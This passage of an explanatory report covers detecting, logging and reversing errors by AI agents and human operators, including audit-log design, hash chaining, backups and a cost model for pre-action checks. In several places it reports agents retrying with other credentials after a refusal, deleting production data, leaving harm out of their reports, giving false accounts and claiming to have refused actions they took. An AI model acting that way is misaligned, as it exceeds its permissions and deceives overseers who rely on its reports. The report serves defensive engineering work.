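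| AWS, October 2025 | Almost none | Almost none | 50 minutes | 107 minutes |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | 23 minutes | 3 minutes | 126 minutes | 53 minutes |

Slow alarms accounted for little of the outages' length. An instant alarm would have shortened Cloudflare's 182-minute November outage by three minutes. Google's engineers were the fastest to find the cause, and the new code had an emergency switch to turn it off, but they didn't finish turning it off everywhere until 40 minutes after the first crashes.

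These four cases probably make alarms look better than they are, because companies often write long public reports about obvious outages but seldom about a wrong number that sat in a database for a year. The Microsoft incidents are a broader sample, but they include only serious ones. Alarms caught 115 of the 156, or 74 percent, before a customer reported them. A quarter of the April 2025 incidents were repaired more than about 32 hours after they began, and a quarter of the May incidents more than 49 hours after. Most of the incidents were overloads, timeouts and crashes in the software that runs the models, so the figures are only a rough guide to operators' errors.

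An alarm also has to keep working when the system it monitors fails. During an outage in June 2025, Google took about an hour to post its first public notice because its status page had failed too. Some customers whose own monitoring ran on Google's cloud received no warning.

### Watching AI agents

A company can monitor an AI agent's behaviour as well as the system's health, and the behaviour may reveal an error before the system shows any effect. Warning signs include an unusual target, such as production when the agent's task is in staging, and many deletions in a short time. Repeated retries are also a warning sign, especially if the agent responds to a refusal by trying other credentials, as one did in a case from Anthropic's incident log.

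Such alarms have to act faster than a person can. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes ten files a second and an alarm goes off at 50 deletions, after five seconds. If the alarm only sends a message and an engineer takes five minutes to respond, the agent deletes another 3,000 files. An alarm that pauses the agent limits the damage much better, though every false alarm then interrupts a task. Counting deletions doesn't help when a single command deletes a whole volume.

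*Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that keep passing a task to other agents until they hit a limit, and groups of agents that exhaust their resources by flooding one another with messages. Monitoring should catch these failures fairly easily because they use so much computing power. A task that ends normally with a wrong result is harder to catch. An agent investigating a fault may stop too soon and name the wrong cause, while every log entry looks ordinary. The paper argues that the usual methods of finding anomalies in logs are inadequate for such failures. The agent's own report of success is also weak evidence, because agents in the replicated incidents often left out the harm they had done. A check on the resulting state, such as a count of rows before and after the task, doesn't depend on that report.

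Most alarms for unusual behaviour need a baseline, a record of what is normal. This is easy to establish for a script. If a nightly clean-up has deleted between 90 and 110 files each time for a year, 150 deletions are worth checking. An agent's normal activity can vary much more. It might delete nothing on Monday while it edits documentation, 4,000 files on Tuesday while it clears out an old test environment, and 12 on Wednesday. An alarm set at 150 deletions would interrupt Tuesday's legitimate work, while one set above 4,000 would miss 3,000 wrong deletions on Thursday.

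A company can avoid this problem by comparing the agent's actions with its current task rather than its history. Even 20 deletions are suspicious if the task is to repair a search function, whereas 4,000 may be normal for clearing out an environment. Like checks before execution, this requires a written record of the task, and a vague request such as "tidy this up" rules out very little.

Without such a record, engineers spend much of their time on alarms about work that is unusual but legitimate. If a company runs 1,000 agent sessions a day and 3 percent of them set off an alarm with a large but proper operation, engineers get 30 needless alarms, which take five hours to check at ten minutes each. As with approval prompts, the last of them will probably get less attention than the first. An ignored alarm still counts as having fired on time, so the delay moves to the third part, the wait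 for someone to respond, and a company that measures only how fast its alarms fire will miss it. In 75 of the 156 serious incidents at Microsoft, engineers only watched, often because the problem was temporary or cleared up by itself. Those alarms weren't false, but engineers may still learn from them that waiting usually works.

There is little evidence on how well monitoring and consistency checks work for agents that change live systems. Bilal and colleagues found fairly strong evidence about agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less about agents that change configurations or carry out repairs. A company can at least measure how quickly it detects and stops an error itself. It can have a script delete 60 dummy files under an agent's identity, without telling the engineers on duty, and time how long it takes for the alarm to fire, for someone to work out what happened, and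 for the script to stop.

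## What can an audit log establish?

After an alarm, engineers have to work out which action caused the damage and what else the same operator changed. They usually start with the audit log, a record of who did what, when and under whose authority. How much they can learn from it depends on decisions made before the error about what to record and where to keep it.

### What an entry must hold

Suppose an engineer named Priya Shah asks a coding agent to remove old test data from staging. The agent uses her credentials and deletes a production volume that holds customer orders. The table compares two entries that a hosting company's system might write for this deletion.

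| | Short entry | Full entry |
|---|---|---|
| Acting identity | p.shah | Coding agent, session 8841 |
| On whose behalf | – | p.shah |
| Task | – | Ticket 3127, "remove old test data from staging" |
| Action and target | DeleteVolume | DeleteVolume, volume 52 (production, customer orders) |
| Permission used | – | Role "storage-admin", through p.shah's credential |
| Result | Success | Volume deleted, recoverable for 48 hours |
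| Time | 9 November, 14:02 | 9 November 2026, 14:02:11 UTC |

An investigator with the full entry can see within a minute that the task concerned staging but the target was in production. The entry also shows which role allowed the deletion and how long the company has to reverse it.

From the short entry alone, the investigator can't tell which volume was deleted, whether anyone asked for the deletion, which permission to narrow, or whether the data is still recoverable. The entry is also misleading because it attributes the agent's action to Shah. Her manager might send her on a training course while the agent keeps using her credential.

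Even the full entry doesn't explain why the agent chose volume 52. The investigator has to look at the earlier entries, which might show that the agent had read an outdated list of staging volumes.

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US government's standards institute, requires each audit record to establish the type of event, its time, place, source and outcome, and the identity of whoever or whatever was involved. Organisations may add other details, such as the access rule that applied. Because the task isn't among the required details, a log can meet the basic requirement without showing whether a deletion matched the work somebody asked for.

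Recording more has drawbacks. NIST notes that logging every file access can slow a system down, and that logs can expose personal information. A full command may also contain a password or token. If the logging software doesn't blank these out, an agent with permission to read the logs could obtain them.

Old log entries matter too, because an error may do no harm for weeks. In Cloudflare's July 2025 outage, the faulty setting was 38 days old when it first did harm. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had no entry for the change. NIST lets each organisation decide how long to keep its logs.

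### When an agent uses a person's credentials

The system can record the full entry only if it can distinguish the agent from Shah, which it can't do if the agent simply presents Shah's credential. If an agent instead has a powerful account that many employees share, the log may not identify the person behind a request. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, the product manager Vivek Vuppala describes an assistant that uses such an account to give an employee access to a dashboard. The log names the account, but nothing records who wanted the access or who approved it.

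In both cases the remedy is a credential that identifies both the user and the agent. Under a standard called OAuth Token Exchange, an agent can act for a user while keeping its own identity, and the receiving system can record both names. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Security Teams Can Manage Agentic AI Risks* calls this a composite identity. A composite identity doesn't help when an agent skips the exchange and uses an old token it found in a file, because the log will then show the token's owner.

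Investigators can sometimes distinguish the agent's commands from Shah's by comparing logs. The software that runs the agent keeps its own list of commands. If that list and the hosting company's log both show a deletion at 14:02:11, the agent probably made it. But if the two clocks may differ by three seconds and Shah was also working at the time, several commands could match. A request number that appears in both logs avoids this problem.

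The log also needs to record approvals. For the Cost Explorer outage, such an entry would show whether Amazon's engineer approved the deletion that Kiro reportedly made, provided that the agent couldn't have created the entry itself. Vuppala points out that a confirmation means nothing if the agent can click its own approve button, and suggests requiring a fingerprint or a passkey for riskier requests. He also wants the record to include what the person saw, because otherwise an investigator learns that somebody clicked "yes" but not whether the prompt mentioned production.

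### Keeping the log intact

An operator can easily destroy a log by mistake. An agent freeing up disk space may delete old log files, and an operator who deletes a database's volume also deletes any log stored on it.

The simplest protection is to keep the log where the operator can't write to it. NIST describes storing records on a physically separate system and letting only some privileged users manage logging, since people under audit could switch it off or edit the entries. According to Open Security Architecture's *AU-09 Protection of Audit Information*, NIST's recommended controls for moderate-risk systems limit who manages logs, but only those for high-risk systems include separate storage. An organisation that follows the moderate set could therefore still lose its log if it loses the machine.

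An append-only log accepts new entries but refuses changes and deletions. Software can enforce this, or the company can write the log to discs that physically can't be rewritten. If someone gets round these protections, hash chaining can expose the alteration. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code, and changing the text almost always changes the code. In a chained log, each code depends on the entry and on the previous code:

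*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, entryₙ).

A toy version shows how this works. Each entry is the number of files that an agent deleted, and its code is the last three digits of

41 × (previous code) + (files deleted).

The chain starts from zero.

| Entry | Files deleted | Calculation | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 41 × 0 + 5 = 5 | 005 |
| 2 | 400 | 41 × 5 + 400 = 605 | 605 |
| 3 | 12 | 41 × 605 + 12 = 24,817 | 817 |

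Suppose someone changes the 400 in entry 2 to 4. Anyone who repeats the calculation gets 41 × 5 + 4 = 209, which doesn't match the stored 605. If the person also replaces 605 with 209, the mismatch moves to entry 3, whose code should now be

41 × 209 + 12 = 8,581, or 581,

instead of 817. Removing entry 2 altogether doesn't work either, because entry 3 would then need the code 217.

But a person who can rewrite the whole log can also change the last code to 581, and then every calculation comes out right. The chain is useful only if somebody else holds a copy of the latest code. If "817" is stored out of the operator's reach, any change to these three entries will show, including the removal of entry 3, which would otherwise leave a shorter chain with no mismatch.

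The toy function is easy to defeat because entry 2 would get the same code whether it recorded 400 deletions or 1,400. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody has found a practical way to produce two different texts with the same code.

A chain reveals changed entries but not events that were never recorded. If the agent deletes another 70 files while the logging program is down, the next entry still follows correctly from the last one, so the chain passes every test. The same happens if nobody turned on logging for that kind of action. Comparing the log with an independent record can reveal the gap. The log above accounts for 417 deletions, so if the independent record shows that the folder has lost 487 files, something deleted 70 without leaving an entry.

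NIST requires an alert when logging fails but lets each organisation decide what else to do, such as overwriting the oldest records or shutting the system down. A shop would lose a lot of money if it stopped all sales because a log was full. It would lose much less by refusing only an agent's delete commands until the log works again, and this would prevent unrecorded deletions, which are the hardest to investigate.

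### Certificate Transparency

The web has a large public system for catching errors by trusted parties. When a browser connects to a site, the site presents a certificate, a statement that links the site's name or address to a cryptographic key. A certificate authority signs the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the name. Browsers and operating systems trust many authorities, and each could issue a certificate for any site, even one that had never dealt with that authority. In 2011 someone broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates.

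That attack led to Certificate Transparency. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes it as a way to detect wrongly issued certificates rather than to prevent them directly.

1. An authority submits each certificate to public logs that independent organisations run.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp as proof of the submission.
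3. Many browsers reject a certificate without proof from at least two logs.
4. Owners of sites search the logs for certificates that they didn't request.

The browsers' rule solves much of the problem of unrecorded events, because an unlogged certificate won't work in those browsers. A company could copy the idea by having its servers refuse any command without a receipt from the log.

The system exposed an error in September 2025. Fina, a Croatian authority, had issued twelve certificates since February 2024 for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's lookup service, without Cloudflare's permission. On 3 September, *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025) listed the certificates on a public mailing list and noted that three were still valid. Cloudflare replied 34 minutes after its team picked up the message. By the next morning, Fina had revoked the remaining certificates, declaring them invalid.

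Fina told Cloudflare that it had made the certificates for internal testing and that an error had occurred "when entering the IP addresses". Twelve certificates with the same wrong address, 1.1.1.1, over 18 months suggest a mistaken belief that the address was free to use in tests, rather than a typing slip. Cloudflare says that people often misuse 1.1.1.1 in this way. Fina had revoked nine of the twelve before the public report, five of them within about half an hour, and still issued more. Its staff evidently knew about the certificates but didn't see what was wrong with them.

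Public logs made the error detectable from the first day, but it took more than 18 months for someone to look. Cloudflare was unusually well placed to notice it, because it helps run the logs and sells a service that watches them. The company admits that its alerts didn't cover certificates for IP addresses, that it couldn't filter out the huge number of legitimate certificates for its many names, and that because of this noise it hadn't turned on alerts for all its domains. Its staff also misjudged two private reports that arrived on 2 and 3 September.

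Cloudflare also calls the detection lucky. Unlike browsers, most programs that use its lookup service don't require proof that a certificate was logged. Fina's certificates would therefore have worked in those that trusted Fina, even if Fina had never logged them. The logs also couldn't show whether anyone else had obtained the matching private keys, which an impostor would have needed. Fina said that the keys never left its control and that it had destroyed them. Cloudflare found no sign of misuse but couldn't verify Fina's claim.

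### The operator's own account

Similar caution applies to an AI agent's explanation of its error. PocketOS's founder published what he called the agent's written confession. A language model generates such a text from the preceding conversation, as it does any other answer, and the text may not describe what led to the action. It may not even mention the harm, as the replicated incidents showed.

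People's accounts are unreliable too, especially once they know the outcome. Both kinds of account are still useful as leads. If an agent reports that it confused two volumes, an investigator can check in the log whether it ever read both names. A system that takes further action should rely on the log alone. In Vuppala's design, the service that grants access reads the approved details from the stored request, "not from anything the agent says".

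A list of the agent's commands is better evidence, but it can omit what those commands did. For example, the list might contain only a command to run a script called clean.sh. If that script started a second program that deleted 312 files from a folder of orders, the list wouldn't show the deletions. The operating system handles every request to open or delete a file, start a program or connect to a network, so it can record the deletions whichever program requested them, without relying on the agent to report them.

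Operating system records also have gaps. When an agent drops a table on a remote database, its machine's operating system records only an encrypted connection, so an investigator needs the database's log to see the command. The records also take up a lot of space and don't show why the agent acted. An agent with full control of the machine could turn the recording off, which is another reason to send the records elsewhere as they are written.

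### How many companies can trace their agents?

An October 2026 survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers suggests that many companies overrate their logs. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, 84 percent claimed visibility into how AI systems access data and systems, but only 49 percent said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. So at least 35 percent claimed visibility without saying they could audit every action. About a quarter named explicitly defining what an agent may do as one of their two main controls for AI, the lowest share for any control.

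The sponsor appears to be Illumio, which sells software for restricting connections between systems. Its vice-president of industry strategy, Raghu Nandakumara, explains the results in the article. The finding that companies neglect explicit limits is convenient for Illumio, but his explanation is plausible. He says companies intend to restrict an agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". A good log would help them set those restrictions because it lists which permissions the agent has used, although someone has to remove the mistaken uses first.

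Other surveys had similar results. Help Net Security's *AI agents have access to key data across the enterprise* (2025) reports that SailPoint, which sells tools for managing access, found in May 2025 that 52 percent of companies could track and audit all the data their agents used or shared. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* reports that 46 percent of organisations could not easily produce a full record of one agent's activity over the past 30 days. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found that 68 percent were highly confident in their visibility of their agents, while 82 percent had discovered agents they didn't know about in the past year. If both figures cover the same respondents, at least half were highly confident despite such a discovery.

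These are all opinions, and nobody tested the logs. Someone who has never reconstructed an agent's error may not know which fields are missing, so even 49 percent could be too high.

### What the rules require

NIST's catalogue already applies to US federal agencies. It specifies what each record must contain and requires agencies to choose which events to log, explain why that choice is adequate for investigating incidents, review the records, and protect them from unauthorised changes. In the current release, from August 2025, the parts on which events to log and what a record contains differ from the previous release only in their cross-references.

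The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime (quoted in AgenticRail's *EU AI Act August 2026*). A July 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now*, 2026).

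The Act's record-keeping requirement will probably never apply to many agents that maintain company servers. The Act's high-risk uses include safety components of critical infrastructure, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that a system meant solely for automation or service efficiency is not a safety component. If an agent deleted a car rental company's bookings, this part of the Act might not require any record of it.

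## When is it safe to rely on detection and recovery?

After engineers find the action that caused the damage, they still have to reverse it. If they can do so quickly and completely, an error does little harm, and a company can let operators act without asking first.

### Three degrees of reversibility

An engineer can undo some actions exactly. If a new setting makes a web server turn visitors away, putting the old setting back returns the server to its earlier state. Undoing other actions means losing data or doing extra work. A company that restores a damaged database from last night's copy loses the orders placed since then, or pays staff to enter them again. Some actions are irreversible. A published password stays known to whoever read it, and a company can't recall a mistaken payment once the recipient has withdrawn the money and disappeared.

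How an action is classified depends partly on how much it would cost to remedy. *Revisable by Design* (2026), which sorts AI agents' actions in a similar way, counts an action as irreversible if the only remedy is prohibitively expensive.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the operator must be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A wrong price in an online shop can violate the last condition within seconds. The shop can restore the old price, but it still has to deal with the customers who bought at the wrong one.

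Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that AI agents use. Of the 203 that change anything, they labelled 115 as irreversible and only 31 as exactly restorable. Sufi later reviewed 148 of these draft labels with an AI assistant's help and agreed with 75. In 67 of the other 73 cases, the review classed the action as harder to reverse. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who might see a change and who would have to repair it, which can't be inferred from a tool's name.

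### Means of recovery

The simplest recovery measure is delayed deletion, which Railway extended to its API after the PocketOS incident. It works only if somebody notices the mistake before the delay ends. With Railway's 48-hour delay, a company that deletes the wrong volume at 6 p.m. on Friday loses it permanently at 6 p.m. on Sunday, before most of its staff return.

A snapshot is a copy of a disk, file or database as it was at one moment. *Parallax* (2026) describes a design for AI agents in which software takes a snapshot of whatever the agent is about to delete or overwrite. Restoring from a scheduled snapshot loses any changes made since it was taken, on average half an hour's worth if snapshots are hourly and twelve hours' worth if they are daily. A snapshot on the same disk as the original is quick to restore, but one command may destroy both.

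A backup is safer in a separate account, under a credential that the operator doesn't hold. PocketOS had no such copy that it could access itself. Version control often doesn't provide one either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* points out that Git keeps a project's history in an ordinary folder, which an agent can delete along with the project. A company also needs several generations of backups. If it keeps only one, tonight's backup will replace the last good copy with data that an operator damaged this afternoon.

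When restoring a copy can't reverse an effect, a compensating action may correct it. In *The Transaction Concept*, Gray (1981) compared such actions to good bookkeeping, in which accountants never alter an old entry but add a new one that corrects it. If a company has underpaid someone, it makes a second payment, which settles the account but doesn't undo any trouble the delay caused. Gray separately classed actions that a system can't take back, such as dispensing cash, as "real" actions.

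Like Povey's optimistic system, the design in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires someone to have supplied a way to reverse each change. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of 435 works offered any kind of rollback, and fewer still could reverse an effect on the outside world, such as a payment.

Recovery can also destroy data. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited one paragraph of a file, and then someone else made a legitimate edit to another. Restoring the snapshot from before the agent's edit removed both edits in all four variants of the test. A merge that removed only the agent's change kept the later work, but when both edits were to the same line, the software had to leave the decision to a person. In a similar database test, removing a table that the agent had created also removed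 a row that somebody had added since. The database then matched its original state exactly, so a before-and-after comparison would not have revealed the loss. These tests were small and hand-picked, so they don't show how often recovery destroys later work. Restoring a busy production database would lose newer data nearly every time, because customers keep adding records while engineers work out what to restore.

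### Rewind, repair, replay

Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, tried to solve this problem for an email service. Suppose an operator sets up a spam filter wrongly on Monday morning and it discards genuine mail all day. Restoring Sunday night's backup removes the bad filter, but it doesn't bring back Monday's mail. Their system recovers in three steps:

1. Rewind. The system returns everything on the mail server, including the operating system, to its state before the error. It doesn't try to reverse changes one at a time, because that would require knowing exactly what the fault had altered.
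2. Repair. The operator corrects the filter, or makes any other change.
3. Replay. The system repeats every delivery and user request since the rewind point, this time on the repaired server.

Replay works because a separate program between the users and the mail server records each request before the server handles it. The log therefore contains "deliver this message to Ana" even if the faulty filter then threw the message away.

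The difficulty is that replay can change what people have already seen. For example, Ana may have read a message on Monday that the corrected filter now removes. During replay, the system compares what each user would see with what they saw the first time. If a message has vanished or changed, the system puts a note in the user's mailbox to explain and apologise. If a user deleted a message after reading a version that has since changed, the system can cancel the deletion and let the user decide again.

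Rejected mail needs different treatment. Someone whose message bounced may have phoned instead or sent it to another address, so delivering it a day later could do harm. So the system doesn't deliver a message on replay if the sender has already received a final rejection. But it delays final rejections, typically by four hours, and meanwhile sends a notice that delivery has failed and will be retried. An operator who finds the mistake within that time can still deliver the mail.

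The same trick should work wherever a company controls when outsiders learn of an action. For example, a bank could hold large payments for an hour. These payments would arrive later, but the bank could cancel a mistaken one before it became irreversible.

Brown and Patterson tested the system with simulated traffic for 10,000 users. It added 62 to 484 milliseconds to typical sessions, and a 120-gigabyte disk could hold about three weeks of the log. During recovery, rewinding took nearly ten minutes, and replay ran only 1.3 times as fast as the original peak traffic, so eight hours of peak traffic would take over six hours to replay. During replay, users could read their mail but not change anything.

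The 2003 tests didn't include human operators. Brown, Chung and colleagues (2004) later tested the tool with people and found that it made the service more dependable, but parts of its behaviour needed improvement.

### Undo for AI agents

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines the consequences of 207 incidents and demonstrated attacks, which give some idea of how well recovery works when AI agents damage files. Where a report described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing were wrong in 68 percent of cases and gave a false account of events in another 11 percent. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a related failure, in which agents take an irreversible action and then claim to have refused.

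Users did better, noticing the harm at once in 83 percent of the reports that covered detection. But among the reports that mentioned recovery, some or all of the loss was permanent in 40 percent, repair took considerable effort in 29 percent, and repair was easy in 31 percent. Public reports favour serious cases, so permanent loss is probably less common in everyday errors. Still, the figures suggest that many users see the damage immediately but cannot reverse it.

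The researchers then built YoloFS, a filesystem (the part of an operating system that stores and finds files) designed for agents. The agent works with what look like ordinary files, but YoloFS keeps all of the agent's changes in a separate store. The real files don't change until the user accepts the result. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and lists the files that the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can go back to any earlier snapshot, but it can't accept its own changes. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens files in sensitive places.

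A test of YoloFS used 11 tasks in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect, such as a formatting tool that also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten of the tasks. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it accepted the changes as a normal part of the job. In one of these, a script copied a project's source code to a staging folder and then deleted the original, and the agent assumed this was how deployment worked.

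The researchers count those three as correctable because the user could still reject the changes. But the user would have to read the list first, and the researchers didn't test whether users would. The projects were also tiny, with at most 41 lines of code, so a deleted file was easy to spot. Convenience was tested more broadly, on 112 routine tasks. Claude Code succeeded 99 percent of the time with YoloFS and 98 percent without it, and average interruptions to the user fell from 0.9 to 0.4 per task.

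YoloFS protects only files on the agent's own machine. It could not have held back the PocketOS deletion, because the agent sent that request to another company over the internet.

### GitLab, 31 January 2017

GitLab.com, where programmers store and discuss their projects, kept its data in a primary database, and a secondary database continuously copied changes from it. On the evening of 31 January, according to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), heavy load left the secondary so far behind that engineers had to empty it and copy everything again.

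The copying program then appeared to hang, without explanation. It was waiting for the primary, which is normal, but GitLab's instructions didn't mention this. At about 23:30 an engineer who suspected that leftover files on the secondary were the cause deleted the data folder again, this time on the primary by mistake. The command deleted about 300 gigabytes before the engineer stopped it.

GitLab had several ways to get the data back, at least on paper.

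| Method | What the engineers found |
|---|---|
| The secondary database | They had just emptied it themselves |
| A daily export to Amazon's storage | The storage area was empty |
| Daily disk snapshots by Azure, the hosting company | GitLab had never turned them on for its database servers |
| A daily snapshot for the staging environment | It worked, but was almost 24 hours old |
| An extra snapshot for staging | It worked and was about six hours old |

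The export had failed because the export program's version didn't match the database. Each failure triggered a warning email, but the receiving mail server rejected these emails because they lacked the right authentication. The extra snapshot existed only because an engineer had wanted fresh data for an experiment that afternoon. Without that snapshot, GitLab would have lost about four times as many hours of work.

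Copying the data back took around 18 hours, because staging used cheap, slow disks. GitLab permanently lost about six hours of changes, which it estimated at 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. The code was safe in a separate store.

GitLab found that nobody had tested the export regularly because nobody was responsible for it. The snapshots that worked were the ones staff loaded into staging every day, which tested them unintentionally. Brown and Patterson deliberately used routine work as a test. Their replay step runs the same code that handles ordinary requests, so that a defect in that code shows up before an emergency.

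A company should therefore rely on a backup only after restoring data from it. A message that last night's backup succeeded doesn't establish that the file is complete or that the current software can read it. To test a backup properly, engineers load it onto an empty machine, compare the contents with the original, and time the whole process. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) likewise treats rollback as a procedure to test in advance, including the tool versions that the old state depends on. GitLab's export failed because it used the wrong version of a tool.

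Afterwards, GitLab planned hourly snapshots, automatic restore tests and a named owner for data safety. It also changed engineers' command prompts to show more clearly which machine they were using. But it focused mainly on improving recovery rather than forbidding dangerous commands, reasoning that a safer delete command blocks only one of many ways to lose data. That is reasonable for errors that GitLab can reverse.

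### What a check is worth

A simple model shows when a check before an action is worth its cost. It uses six quantities:

- *k* is the cost of the check, including the delay when it blocks a harmless action.
- *p* is the chance that the action is wrong.
- *c* is the share of wrong actions that the check catches.
- *L* is the loss from a wrong action if nobody repairs it.
- *d* is the chance that someone detects the error in time to repair it.
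- *r* is the share of the loss that they then recover.

The expected cost per action is

*k* + *p*(1 − *c*)*L*(1 − *dr*).

Without a check, *k* and *c* are both zero. In the invented cases below, a colleague spends twelve minutes on the check at $100 an hour, so *k* is $20. The check catches 80 percent of errors.

The first case is a configuration change. One in 100 is wrong, a wrong one would cost $10,000, and engineers notice 95 percent of errors in time to recover 90 percent of the loss. Without the check, the expected cost is

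0.01 × $10,000 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.9) = $14.50.

With the check it is

$20 + 0.2 × $14.50 = $22.90.

The second case is the deletion of a volume that has no backup. Only one deletion in 1,000 is wrong, but a wrong deletion costs $1,000,000 and the company recovers none of it. In the third case, the company has backups under separate credentials, always notices the loss in time, and recovers 90 percent of it.

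| Action | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration change | $14.50 | $22.90 |
| Volume deletion, no recovery | $1,000 | $220 |
| Volume deletion, separate backups | $100 | $40 |

The company should skip this check for configuration changes and rely on recovery. It should use both the check and backups for deleting the volume, even though the deletion is a tenth as likely to be wrong as a configuration change. The backups are worth $900 per deletion without the check and $180 with it, before subtracting the cost of keeping them. Each control is worth less when the other exists because it has less damage left to prevent.

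Rearranging the formula gives a general rule. A check is worth having when

*k* < *pcL*(1 − *dr*).

For the configuration change, the right-hand side is $11.60, so a $20 review by a colleague costs too much, but an automatic check that catches the same share of errors for a few cents is worth having. If the reviewer catches only 13.6 percent of errors, as Anthropic's testers did, a $20 review of a volume deletion saves on average $13.60 when there are backups and $136 when there are none, so it is worth paying for only when the company can't recover the data.

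The value of *r* is a guess until someone has tested the backup. If the backup has only an even chance of working, the average recovery falls from 90 to 45 percent, and the expected cost of deleting a volume without the check rises from $100 to $550.

### What the model leaves out

The formula multiplies the error rate by the share of errors that the check misses and then by the share that recovery doesn't restore. This assumes that the two failures are independent. In an example from Gray, two mirrored disks, which hold identical data, should both be down at once about every 3,000 years if they fail independently, but a more realistic analysis gave 800 years. Mirroring also doesn't protect against an operator's error, because a deletion on one disk happens on the other as well.

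Suppose that someone has labelled the production volume "old test data". The agent deletes it, the reviewer reads the label and approves, and the backup program has been skipping the volume for the same reason. If a shared cause like this defeats both controls in one error out of ten, and the rest behave as before, the expected cost with both controls is

$20 + 0.1 × $1,000 + 0.9 × $20 = $138,

instead of $40. The check is still worth having, since the cost without it would be $190. A delay on every deletion would help in the mislabelled cases, because it keeps the volume whatever the label says.

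Averages also hide extreme losses. Suppose that one configuration error in 100 costs $1,000,000 instead of $10,000. The average loss is then $19,900. If recovery works as well as before, the expected cost is $28.86 without the check and $25.77 with it, so the check now pays for itself. The company might not know this from experience, because even after 50 configuration errors there is a 60 percent chance that none has cost $1,000,000.

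The average cost also doesn't show whether a company could survive a single large loss. If it deletes 1,000 volumes a year without a check or backups, it has a 63 percent chance of at least one million-dollar loss. The check reduces that to 18 percent. With backups as well, the risk depends on what recovering 90 percent means. If every restore brings back nine tenths of the value, no single error costs more than $100,000. If nine restores in ten work perfectly and the tenth fails completely, there is still a 2 percent chance each year of losing the full million. The modeled average is $40 per deletion in both cases, but a company with $500,000 in the bank should pay a good deal to avoid the second.

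Finally, the model treats the error rate as fixed, although operators may take more risks when they know that something will catch their mistakes. For a volume with backups, the check stops paying for itself if it makes operators err four times as often, since

$20 + 4 × $20 = $100,

which is the cost without it. The backups have more to spare. Without the check, operators would have to err ten times as often before the backups did no good.

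There is little evidence on how large this effect is. GitLab left the Azure snapshots off because it assumed that its other backups were enough, but that decision about which safeguards to use doesn't show that its engineers typed commands less carefully. Brown and Patterson thought that undo would reduce operators' stress and let them try out repairs safely, which could lower the error rate, but they left its effect on behaviour for later study.

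One YoloFS task suggests that agents may check less before acting when they can undo the results. The task involved running a program whose source code wasn't available. Without YoloFS, Claude Code took the program apart to see what it did and asked the user before running it. With YoloFS, it ran the program, saw that a file was missing, and restored the snapshot. The difference could be due to chance, since this was a single task, and running the program first was harmless because YoloFS could reverse everything the program did. If an agent did the same with a program that sends payments, it would notice the mistake just as quickly, but restoring the snapshot would not bring the money back.
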